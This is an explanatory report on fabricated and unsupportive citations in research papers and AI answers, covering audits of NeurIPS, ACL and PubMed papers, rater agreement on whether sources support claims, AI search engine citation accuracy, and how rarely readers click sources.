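Sometimes the database is wrong. Xu and colleagues found the same incorrect title for AugMix, a well-known machine-learning paper, in 16 papers. They traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. The largest group, 229 references, were correct in the printed paper and garbled only in the publisher's data.

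A checker who has tried the title, the authors and the cited volume may still be unsure whether a reference exists. Bienz and colleagues suggest that publishers ask authors for a DOI or a copy of any reference that is difficult to find. This seems fair, since an author who has read the work should be able to provide one of these in a single email, even for a chapter in an obscure volume.

A search can also return a record of a work that does not exist. One invented title in Bienz and colleagues' set appeared on ResearchGate, a networking site where anyone can upload a paper. The document had empty figures and bulleted lists in place of paragraphs, and it was uploaded on the submission deadline for the conference whose paper cited it. Google Scholar has the same problem on a larger scale because it creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found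 that such entries with no real publication behind them have multiplied since 2024. Their own procedure accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so a fake that enough authors had copied would have counted as real. Confirming a reference therefore requires finding the work itself or a publisher's record of it, since a search engine entry is not enough.

### How many reach print

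GPTZero, the source of Ansari's data, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and reported 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero sells a detector, so it has a commercial interest in finding many fabrications, but its staff checked each flagged citation by hand before reporting it.

Academic audits without that interest had similar findings. Sakai and colleagues counted 20 affected papers at the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025. The conferences grew, but the share of affected papers also rose, from 0.28% to 2.59%. EMNLP 2025 alone had 154 affected papers, more than 100 of them in its main tracks, so weak workshops alone don't explain the rise. Bienz and colleagues found no untraceable citations in the 2021 proceedings of their four conferences, but found 38 in 2025, across 13 of 353 papers.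 None of the papers acknowledged using AI to generate citations, though all four conferences required authors to disclose AI use.

The population studies cover far more papers and report much lower rates. Topaz and colleagues examined 2.47 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection, published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. Their software compared each reference with the record under its PubMed number. If the two didn't match, it searched for the reference in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted it as fabricated if none of them had it. The software found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

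The same team then audited 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing, and published the results in *PNAS* in autumn 2026. According to the university's announcement, carried in Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in the first quarter of 2026. More than a third of the 1,135 fabricated references were in 27 papers.

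| Papers audited | References eligible for the check | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | Those in 4,841 accepted papers | 1 in 91 |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | Those mentioning these conferences or arXiv | 1 in 39 |
| Four high-performance computing conferences, 2025 | All | 1 in 27 |
| PubMed Central, early 2026 | Those with a PubMed number | 1 in 277 |
| Science, engineering and computing, early 2026 | Those with a DOI | 1 in 435 |

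The middle column probably explains a good part of the difference. An invented reference with no PubMed number never entered the Lancet audit, and one with no DOI never entered the *PNAS* audit. Bienz and colleagues noticed that the vast majority of citations in their conference papers had neither a DOI nor an arXiv number. The *PNAS* audit found 11.1 affected papers per 10,000 in computer science over the whole period, compared with 259 per 10,000 at the language-processing conferences in 2025. AI conferences may well attract more careless use of AI, but a check that skips most references will also find fewer invented ones.

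To test their software, Topaz and colleagues had three reviewers examine 500 entries without seeing its verdicts. The reviewers confirmed 91% of those the software had called fabricated. The study didn't measure how many fabrications the software missed, so one in 277 is best read as a minimum. In the *PNAS* audit, two experts confirmed 85.8% of 400 flagged references.

To estimate how many references are fabricated, Zhao and colleagues matched 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (mostly social science) and PubMed Central against large databases, and measured the share with no match in each month. That share was stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. They attributed the stable level to typos, obscure sources and software errors, and anything above it to language models. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.3% have none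 now, the method would estimate 3,000 fabrications in a batch of one million references, but it would not show which references were fabricated.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Extending the trend to the end of the year gave an estimate of 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections in 2025. The excess was larger in arXiv subfields where the writing showed more signs of AI use (correlation 0.44).

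Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years for the Lancet audit. The audit used only the open-access part of PubMed Central, which explains some of the gap, and its requirement for a PubMed number must account for much of the rest. Zhao and colleagues' method could also overestimate, because a real work cited in 2020 has had years to reach the databases, while one cited in August 2025 may have had only months. Any such delay would look like an excess of fabricated references. They nevertheless regard their estimate as a lower bound because they counted only references with untraceable titles. The true number for biomedicine probably lies between the two, and the trend goes in the same direction in both.

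### Did anyone look?

The 100 fabricated references that GPTZero found at NeurIPS were all in accepted papers. A fabricated reference that a reviewer had spotted would normally not have reached an accepted paper. Audits of published papers therefore count only the fabricated references that reviewers missed, so they can't show what share reviewers miss.

Zhao and colleagues came closer by comparing papers before and after a checkpoint. Using 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, they estimated that 78.8% of fabricated references in submissions got past moderation. Rejected manuscripts had 4.5 times the rate of fabricated references of accepted ones, although arXiv does not ask its moderators to audit references. The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication and found that journals removed few fabricated references, with 85.3% still present in the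 published versions. Some of those that remained may be real works that the databases lacked, which a journal would have no reason to remove. Authors may also have dropped some of the missing 14.7% themselves while revising.

None of this shows whether the reviewers had tried to check the references. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers and received 94 valid responses. Of the 30 people who answered as reviewers, 23 (76.7%) said that they do not thoroughly check references. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 59% to 88%. They recruited respondents through social media and emails to 300 researchers, and people who care about the problem may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have exaggerated their diligence, since 86.7% claimed to verify references, while 41.5% of authors admitted pasting in citation records without checking.

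Of the same 30 reviewers, 24 (80%) said they had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. Even careful reviewers could give that answer if few of the papers they read contained one. If 1% of submissions contain a fake reference, a reviewer who has read 20 papers has only an 18% chance of having encountered one. Submissions may be much worse than accepted papers, though. Bienz and colleagues mention an investigation that found AI hallucinations in 60 of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. At that rate, a reviewer of 20 papers would almost certainly have encountered one.

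Checking references takes a lot of work, so it is understandable when reviewers don't do it. The median paper in Sakai and colleagues' collection had 39 references. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to go through their 2,530 flagged citations, with two people checking each one. Bienz and colleagues' software cuts the number needing a manual check to between 5 and 10 per paper, which is manageable for an author but still a lot of work for someone reviewing several papers for free. In the survey, 91.5% of respondents thought authors were mainly responsible for accurate citations.

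Authors don't always check whether their references exist. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, a Chinese magazine article on retractions, describe a commentary about the ageing brain that *PNAS* published in September 2025. Its two authors used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references and did not check the output. Most of the dozen or so published references matched nothing in public databases, and the journal retracted the commentary in July 2026. Checking would have been unusually easy, because the authors already had the correct PubMed numbers.

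There is little evidence about people who check references and still miss a fabricated one. Maxim Topaz, who led the two Columbia audits and has studied AI for 15 years, has an example from his own work. He told 林 (2026), in the Chinese newspaper interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that such systems invent things, had checked all the citations. He still missed one that the chatbot had fabricated. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, it also passed several layers of peer review before an editor caught it. But this is one person's recollection, and he doesn't say how he checked. He may have only read through the list for anything odd, which is a much weaker check than Linardon and colleagues' procedure. His failure would be far more surprising if he had searched for every title.

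The three reviewers who validated the Lancet software examined the same entries carefully but still sometimes disagreed about whether one was fabricated. Their agreement score (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.71. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a second person rechecked every candidate for which the first had found no credible record. These checkers were given entries that software had already marked as suspicious, whereas an author or reviewer starts with a full list of references, almost all of them real, and has to decide which ones to suspect.

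Measuring that would require giving people reference lists with a known number of fabrications, asking them to check the lists, and recording which references they search for and how many fabrications they find. None of the audits described here did this. Zhao and colleagues' persistence rates and the reviewers' survey answers both fit a simpler explanation, that hardly anyone searches for the references. They give little reason to think that a person who looks up the title, opens the cited volume and compares the authors would often be fooled.

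## How do people judge whether a real source supports a claim?

A short letter from 1980 is a good test case for checking whether a source supports a claim, because it is real, easy to read and on topic, yet researchers have cited it wrongly for decades. It states that "the development of addiction is rare" among hospital patients with no history of addiction. According to *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the letter had more than 1,700 citations on Google Scholar by September 2026, and researchers often used it as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. Leung and colleagues found in 2017 that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients.

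Suppose an AI answer cites this letter for the sentence "Opioids rarely cause addiction in people with chronic pain."

### From the paywall to a verdict

The checker first has to get the text. Fang and colleagues surveyed 203 peer reviewers, and 82 (40%) named restricted access to cited papers as an obstacle. A free abstract can reveal an obvious mismatch, such as the ophthalmology paper in the vaccine answer, but it may leave out the detail that decides a closer case. A checker who can't read the full text in such a case can only answer "unknown". In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) gave raters a separate option for paywalls and dead links.

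Next, the checker isolates the claim. A sentence often contains several claims, and it may be unclear which of them a citation covers. In "Cups can be made of glass or plastic", with one citation after "glass" and another after "plastic", neither source has to support the whole sentence. Short replies leave out part of the claim, so the checker has to supply it, as with the reply about George Harrison's age.

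Liu and colleagues told raters to ignore the citations while working out what a statement meant. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source until the rater had decided whether the statement made sense without it. They had found that hiding it made raters stricter, since a reader who can see the source may use it to fill gaps in a vague statement.

Then the checker has to find the relevant passage. In the survey, 128 reviewers (63%) had trouble locating the exact statement, and only lack of time was a more common complaint. Searching the document for a number or an unusual term is quick if the answer copied one, but it fails if the answer paraphrased the source or took its claim from a chart. A checker who doesn't find a supporting passage has to read the rest of the document before concluding that there is none.

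Finally, the checker compares the claim with the passage, one detail at a time. For the opioid letter, the comparison looks like this.

| Detail | The AI answer's claim | The letter |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People with chronic pain | Hospital patients with no history of addiction |
| Setting | Anywhere, including at home | Hospitals |
| Number | "Rarely" | "Rare" |
| Date | Present tense | 1980 |
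| Hedges | None | Excludes patients with a history of addiction |
| Causal wording | Opioids "cause" addiction | Addiction "develops" in patients |

The words "rare" and "addiction" match, so the citation looks right at a glance. But the claim is mostly about people the letter doesn't cover. Many people with chronic pain take opioids at home, and Fang and colleagues point out that much opioid addiction occurs at home. The causal wording also differs, but this matters less, because a low rate of addiction would be unlikely if the drugs often caused it.

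The letter supports a weaker version of the claim, so the verdict is partial support. The citation would have fully supported an answer stating that a 1980 letter reported addiction to be rare among hospital patients with no history of it. Even then, a short letter from 1980 might not be good evidence for anything a patient needs to know today.

Some differences between claim and source are less serious. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, sorted examples from studies of medical journals into major and minor errors. In one minor error, an article gave the number of patients as 42, while the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In another, an article stated that blood retinol levels had no association with later cancer, but the study it cited had looked only at breast cancer. In a major error, a reassurance about lead levels in human blood was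 based on a study of rats, which had found that kidney damage persisted after blood lead had returned to normal.

By this definition, a minor error leaves the source's meaning roughly intact. The retinol example shows how much judgment it takes to decide whether an error is minor. Writing "cancer" instead of "breast cancer" is a minor error if the article is about breast cancer, but a serious overstatement if a reader uses the claim to decide about lung cancer. The opioid claim also replaces a narrow group with a broad one, and that error is hard to call minor.

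### What the attribution standard leaves to the rater

Researchers who grade citations usually need a rule that many raters can apply. The most influential is the "According to *P*, *s*" test, where *P* is the source and *s* is the statement, which Rashkin and colleagues call "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). Their full definition also requires that the system supplied the source and that the text is a statement, rather than, say, a question, and is clear in context.

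The definition also requires the rater to interpret the statement as of a specific time. An encyclopedia entry that dates George Harrison's death to November 2001 supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" if the system wrote that sentence in 2021, but not if it wrote it in 2010.

The raters answered one yes-or-no question: whether the source supported all of the information in the output. Their instructions were to assume nothing beyond the text, and to answer no if the output was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even slight details. The opioid claim fails by this rule, and so does a long summary with one unsupported detail.

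Even a rule this strict leaves several decisions open. The test's "generic hearer" doesn't exist, so a real person with a particular education and culture has to judge instead. The definition includes "a chosen level of confidence" but doesn't specify the level. Raters also differ in what they count as an assumption. One answer in the study stated that John Mayer had created a charity called the Back to You fund, but the source paragraph gave the founder's name only as "mayer". The trained raters accepted this as support. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, rejected it because the paragraph might have been about another Mayer, even though it later mentions "john mayer items" in the fund's auctions.

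The researchers let raters set aside any item whose source required expert knowledge to understand. This makes sense for testing a rule, but it removes the cases where a layperson is most likely to misjudge support. The study's agreement figures therefore apply to news articles, encyclopedia text and tables that an ordinary reader can follow.

### The first large audit of AI search engines

In 2023, Liu and colleagues used the AIS test to audit four AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They put 1,450 queries to each in February and March, including past Google searches, new Reddit questions and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. They recruited 34 raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, after giving them a qualifying test with personal feedback.

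Each rater first scored an answer's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 5 without seeing its citations. The rater then removed sentences that needed no source, such as questions to the user, but kept almost every factual sentence, even one as obvious as "The sky is blue." Finally, the rater opened each cited page and judged whether it gave the sentence full, partial or no support. If a sentence had several citations, the rater also judged whether they fully supported it together.

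Citation recall was the share of the remaining sentences that their citations fully supported. Citation precision was the share of citations that supported their sentence. A citation that partly supported its sentence counted toward precision only when the sentence's citations together fully supported it and none did so alone. For example, an answer might have three sentences, the first with two citations that each support a different half of it, the second with one citation that doesn't support it, and the third with no citations. Its recall would be one in three, and its precision would be two in three.

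| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

About half of the sentences lacked full support, and a quarter of the citations did not support the sentences they were attached to. YouChat left most of its sentences unsupported, which greatly lowered overall recall (the share of sentences with full support). The other three engines averaged 65.0% recall.

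One of the failed citations shows how similar wording can mislead. Asked about discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope, a system answered that the telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet outside the solar system, and cited a NASA page. The words "first", "Webb" and "exoplanet" all appear on that page, but it describes the first time researchers used Webb to confirm an exoplanet, not the first time any telescope photographed one.

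Raters gave higher usefulness scores to the engines with less accurate citations. Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest usefulness score, while YouChat had the lowest precision and the highest usefulness score. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between the two measures. The four engines' averages in the table give the same figure, so it appears to be based on four data points. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 4% of the time. The usefulness scores also differ by less than 0.3 on a five-point scale. This is suggestive evidence about four products, and it doesn't show that an individual engine's more useful answers have worse citations.

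The proposed explanation is plausible, though. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of the pages it cited. A page nearly always supports text copied from it, but that text may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate statements about biological evolution. A system that departs from its sources can write a more relevant answer, but it also has more chances to write something they don't contain. The raters scored usefulness without seeing the citations, so a fluent but invented statement didn't lower the system's score at that stage.

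### How often raters agree

Two careful people can read the same source and disagree about whether it supports a claim. Liu and colleagues had three raters each judge a sample of 250 answers, and any two raters gave the same verdict on 82.0% of citations. Some of that agreement is due to chance. If raters could only pass or fail a citation, and passed about three quarters of them at random, two raters would agree about 62% of the time. In that case, 82% agreement would correspond to a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of only about 0.5. With three possible verdicts, chance would account for less of the agreement and kappa would be somewhat higher.

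Rashkin and colleagues got better results from nine full-time raters in Hyderabad, after training them in stages and giving them feedback on recurring errors. These raters agreed with each other more than they agreed with the two researchers acting as experts, who were generally harder on the AI system. Training probably taught the raters a shared way of settling doubtful cases, which is useful for ranking systems but doesn't show that the raters' judgments were correct.

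Wu and colleagues built a checking system called SourceCheckup and had doctors judge whether medical sources supported an AI's statements. Their preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the panel of doctors 88% of the time. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors: GenAI and Erroneous Medical References*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, adds that the doctors agreed with one another less often than that, so two doctors reading the same source disagreed in more than one case in ten about whether it supported a statement.

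The software could still be a less accurate judge than a doctor, because a panel's verdict is easier to match than one person's. Suppose three doctors each give the correct yes-or-no verdict 93% of the time, independently. Any two agree in 0.93² + 0.07² = 87% of cases, while the majority is right almost 99% of the time. Software that is right 89% of the time would match the majority in 88% of cases, which is more often than two of the doctors agree, even though it is less accurate than any of them.

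| Who made the judgments | Kind of source | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained raters, with each other (Rashkin and colleagues) | News, encyclopedia text, tables | 88% to 92% | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| The same raters, with two experts | News, encyclopedia and web passages | 78% to 86% | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Crowd workers (Liu and colleagues) | Web pages | 82% | No figure |
| Doctors (Wu and colleagues) | Medical sources | Below 88% | No figure |

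Raters' speed varies much more than their agreement. Once they had practice, the Hyderabad raters took 73 seconds per chatbot answer and 264 seconds per news summary, where the source was a whole article. In the pilot, when they also had to write down their reasons, they took more than six minutes per answer and more than eleven per summary. The crowd workers who audited the search engines spent about four minutes on each answer, including scoring its fluency and usefulness, so they can't have read many of the cited pages in full.

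Experts take longer to check a claim when they start without a source. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports that they spent between 10 minutes and an hour per review evaluating and fact-checking a model's answers. Most of the models gave no citations, so these times include finding the evidence as well as reading it.

### How often scholars get it wrong

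Human authors also misrepresent their sources, and medical researchers have studied this since the 1980s. They call any citation whose source doesn't match the claim a "quotation error", even if the author didn't use quotation marks. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 such studies covering 32,074 citations and found errors in 16.9% (95% confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0), and major errors in 8.0%. The rate has not improved since the 1980s.

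Total errors include "secondary quotations", in which an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from another source. These made up 5.3% of citations in the studies that counted them. Many AI systems also cite reviews and news pages this way, but audits of AI answers don't normally count it as an error.

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier version of the analysis, gave a much higher total of 25.4%. Most of the drop comes from a change in how the error rate is calculated. Many studies had counted errors per entry in the reference list, but authors cite each entry about 1.56 times on average. If a paper's 100 references appear 156 times in the text and 25 of those citations are wrong, the error rate is 25% per reference and 16% per citation. With the newer method, the 28 studies from the 2015 analysis yield 17.0%.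 Mogull made a similar correction, left out secondary quotations and got 14.5%. About two thirds of those errors were major.

The corrected figure may be too low. Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of citations for 22 studies, which averaged 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the rest. Results vary so widely that a new study's figure could plausibly fall anywhere between 5% and 46%. Raters agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.73 in the seven studies that reported it.

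The table sets these rates beside those for AI systems, including Jeong's audit of biomedical answers.

| Text | Who graded it | Error rate if partial support fails | Error rate if only unsupportive or major errors fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journal articles, 1984 to 2022 | Researchers | 16.9% | 8.0% |
| AI search engines, 2023 | Crowd workers | 25.5% | No figure |
| Biomedical AI answers, Jeong | GLM-5.1 | 62.6% | 15.9% |
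| Biomedical AI answers, Jeong | Claude Opus 4.7 | No figure | 10.6% |

The last column gives the fairer comparison. A major error and Jeong's "no" verdict both mean that the source gives the claim little or no support, and the AI rate in that column is 1.3 to 2 times the human rate. The column that includes partial support is much less reliable. The 62.6% comes mostly from a language model's "partial" verdicts, while the human studies counted minor errors only when a researcher noticed a definite discrepancy. The search engine evaluation used a third rule, which gave credit for some partial support.

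None of these studies had the same people grade both journal articles and AI answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. AI answers probably have more unsupportive sources than published medical papers. But about one in six citations by human authors is also unsound, and about one in twelve is entirely misleading.

Journalists don't always meet the strict standard either. Rashkin and colleagues had raters check 200 sets of bullet-point highlights that CNN and the Daily Mail had published with their articles. The raters found that the article fully supported only 54.1% of the sets that made sense on their own. The automatic summaries in the same test scored between 87% and 99%, mostly because those systems copied much of their text from the articles.

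### Do checking aids help?

If finding the passage takes so much of the effort, software could find it for the reader. Irons, Cooper and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested two such aids in an experiment published in March 2026. They recruited 162 people online and gave each 15 short statements to check against three popular science articles about threatened animals. A typical statement named the location of a study or summarized its main finding. About 30% of the statements contained plausible errors, which the researchers had told a language model to write.

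One group got the full article as a PDF, another got only the three paragraphs that shared the most distinctive words with the statement, and a third got only a language model's explanation. The last two rows of the results table are estimates because the paper doesn't give the exact figures behind them.

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
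| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Statements accepted as true | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong statements caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right statements accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The estimates are calculated from the rows above them. Let *r* be the share of wrong statements that people reject and *k* the share of right statements that they accept. Accuracy is then 0.7*k* + 0.3*r*, and the acceptance rate is 0.7*k* + 0.3(1 − *r*). Subtracting the acceptance rate from accuracy cancels *k* and leaves 0.6*r* − 0.3. For the explanation group, the difference is 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so *r* is about 0.41.

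Both aids saved time, but people with explanations missed more than half of the wrong statements. This wasn't obvious from overall accuracy, because someone who accepted every statement without reading anything would score 70%, and the explanation group gained on the right statements much of what it lost on the wrong ones. All three groups were about equally confident, so the participants apparently didn't notice the problem. The explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that had supposedly extracted the statements, from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, although people trusted the explanations no more than other participants trusted the passages or the article.

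Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify each statement, right or wrong. Some of its explanations objected to a wrong statement, but most supported whatever statement it was given. Participants, however, were told that the AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct, and they couldn't open the article to check. The experiment therefore shows what happens when readers rely on a one-sided explanation without access to the source. A model that gave the evidence for and against might do less harm, and the researchers suggest testing that.

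Passages did well because the reader still had to make the comparison. But people given passages rejected more correct statements, perhaps because three paragraphs sometimes left out information they needed. Most of the trouble came from statements that summarized a finding or listed several items. On those, people given the full article were significantly more accurate than people given explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people given passages, though that difference could be chance. AI research reports contain many such statements. The participants were members of the public paid to read short articles, and a specialist checking a technical paper might use the aids differently.

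### What peer reviewers check

Peer reviewers are among the few people with a duty to judge whether sources support claims. In a study published in October 2026, Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 more about how they do this. All of them were authors at either CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, or AAAI, a large AI conference.

The interviewed reviewers mostly checked the sources that supported the paper's main argument, such as the method it built on or the rival system it claimed to beat, and skipped background citations. One reviewer opened references mainly to learn something, and another thought that checking them was the author's job. Several relied on their knowledge of the field, which doesn't help in an unfamiliar one. One thought that a reviewer without expert knowledge couldn't verify 90% of the citations. In the survey, reviewers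 rated citations to methods as more important than background ones, and reported checking more of them and putting more effort into the checks.

This is a sensible way to spend limited time, but it can miss unsupported citations of sources like the opioid letter. A sentence about how rarely patients become addicted would usually appear as background in the introduction, where few reviewers would check its source. Later authors can then cite the paper that repeated the claim, or copy its reference, without reading the letter.

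Time was the most common obstacle, named by 178 of the 203 reviewers (88%). The average CHI paper in 2024 had more than 80 citations. The trained raters in Hyderabad needed 264 seconds to check a summary against one news article. At that pace, 80 checks would take almost six hours, and research papers are longer and harder to read than news articles. Nearly half of the reviewers also mentioned mental effort, and 43% mentioned unfamiliar subject matter.

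Reviewers get little guidance on checking citations. Fang and colleagues read six conferences' 2026 instructions for reviewers. Only one, the machine-learning conference ICLR, encouraged reviewers to look up citations, and none explained how to judge whether a source supports a claim. Of the 188 survey participants who consult such instructions, 14 had seen detailed advice on checking citations. Participants who paid more attention to the guidelines reported checking more, but this may be because conscientious reviewers do both.

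The survey relied on self-reports, and fewer than 5% of the researchers invited took part. Those who did probably care more about citations than most, so typical reviewers may check even less. Of the 203, 72 (35%) said they would like a tool that finds the exact supporting passage in the cited source, nearly twice as many as wanted one that checks whether the claim is faithful to the source. The CSIRO experiment supports that preference, at least for short articles and simple claims.

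## Why is an unsupportive source harder to catch than a fabricated one?

Peer reviewers seem to find it harder to check whether a source supports a claim than whether the source exists. In the survey by Fang and colleagues, 72 reviewers wanted help finding the supporting passage, while 15 asked for a tool that confirms a reference exists. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* also treats support as harder to check. In its three-level ranking, the "Fabrication Severity Stack", the hardest problem to catch is a real paper with correct details that doesn't back the claim, because catching it often takes the full text and an analysis of what the text means. The ranking is based on the steps each check involves, not on a count of what people caught.

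An unsupportive source could be harder to catch for three reasons. Its link opens normally, while an invented web address gives an error page. Checking whether it supports a claim takes longer than looking up a title. Two careful people are also more likely to disagree about whether a source supports a claim than about whether it exists. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For instance, giving two doctors more time won't make them agree about what a trial report shows.

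### What a click reveals

Jeong argues that a reader is more inclined to trust a citation to the wrong paper than an obvious fabrication, because the link still opens. In the vaccine answer, the reader has to read at least the title to notice that the article is about eyes. If the article had been about vaccines but not their efficacy, even the title wouldn't have helped.

The other half of the argument is that an invented reference is easy to spot, which is more true of web addresses than of DOIs. An invented web address usually leads to an error page, but most of the fabricated references that Linardon and colleagues found had a DOI that opened an unrelated article, so the reader was in the same position as with the vaccine answer.

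An error page is also a poor sign of fabrication, so a bad link can't replace checking whether the reference exists. In the same reviews, 61% of the DOIs that failed to lead to the cited paper belonged to real references. Rao and colleagues describe a 2024 test on medical systematic reviews in which only 16 to 20% of the DOIs in the chatbots' real references were accurate.

### Who clicks

Whether a link opens matters only to people who click on it, and few do. The largest body of evidence is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which tracked the browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025 and collected 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 of which produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. They clicked on an ordinary search result in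 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

The 1% figure is probably a little low. Pew had to run the searches again in April to recover the summaries, and recorded at most three sources from each, so it would have missed clicks on a fourth source or on a link that had since changed. Google criticized the study more broadly for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). Google has an interest in that dispute, which is mostly about whether summaries reduce publishers' traffic. But even if the true figure were 5%, readers would open no source in 95% of visits. The bigger limitation is that many searches, such as one for a shop's closing time, give readers no reason to check the answer.

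In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 participants to use a chatbot with web search to write a short essay on a controversial question, such as whether the US should permit clinical gene editing of human embryos, eggs or sperm. The instructions told them to use credible and accurate information, which gave them a reason to check the sources. Four groups saw sources in different layouts and a fifth saw none.

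Two of the layouts always showed each source's title, website and an extract, and people in those groups moved the cursor over the sources 24 to 27 times each, compared with 4 to 5 times in the other two. Some of those movements must have been the cursor crossing a large box on its way elsewhere. The groups averaged 0.32 to 0.85 clicks per person, and most people never clicked. Since participants sent nearly five messages each, this is about one click for every 5 to 15 answers. People clicked least in the layout that showed a preview when the cursor rested on a citation, and He and Liu suggest that the preview took the place of opening the source. A title and an extract can show that a source is off topic, but they are rarely enough to tell whether it supports a specific claim.

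Even people asked to judge an answer's accuracy seldom click its references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates studied answers from nine AI systems and evaluated their accuracy, with no instructions about the references. Hover and click rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. The students still rated their satisfaction with most systems above 4 out of 5. The study was small and preliminary, the systems date from July 2025, and a cursor log misses anyone who reads a reference without touching it. Still, being asked to judge accuracy should probably encourage more clicking than ordinary use does.

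### Trust without checking

Citations might affect what people believe even if they don't open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Their 303 participants each typed in ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Some participants saw answers with no citations, and others saw one or five. Among those who saw citations, some got web pages that a Google search had returned for that answer, and the rest got pages returned for other participants' questions.

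In one experiment, citations raised trust in ChatGPT's answers even when they were random, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The random citations linked to real pages on unrelated topics, so the experiment tested an extreme kind of unsupportive source but included no invented addresses. The relevant pages came from a search run after ChatGPT had written the answer, so some of them may not have supported it either.

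Participants could check a citation by resting the cursor on it, which displayed the web address. They checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. Those who checked trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people check what they already distrust. Checking could also lower trust, since a web address about an unrelated subject is a good reason to give a lower rating. Trust averaged 7.55 for answers whose random citations people had checked and 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference well within chance. So a random citation may no longer raise trust once someone checks it. But there were few such answers, and participants chose which citations to check.

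Distrust doesn't always seem to prompt checking. In Fang and colleagues' survey, reviewers who found citations more trustworthy reported checking more of them. Perhaps reviewers who regard citations as a serious part of the argument both trust and check them. The two studies don't contradict each other outright, because one measured a cursor movement and the other relied on self-reports.

To the large majority of readers who never click a citation, a fabricated reference and an unsupportive source look the same. Both appear as a number or a title at the end of a sentence, and both presumably add the same trust. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a long line of scholarship that similarly treats citations between human authors as ways to persuade readers and make a claim more credible. Whether a link works can matter only to the minority who follow it.

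### What each check costs

A checker can find out whether a reference exists by searching a catalogue for its title, a fixed string of words that is either listed or not. Checking whether the source supports a claim is harder because the support can be in any wording, or implied by two separate pages together. The checker also has to find the source and get access to its text first, so a support check takes effort beyond the existence check.

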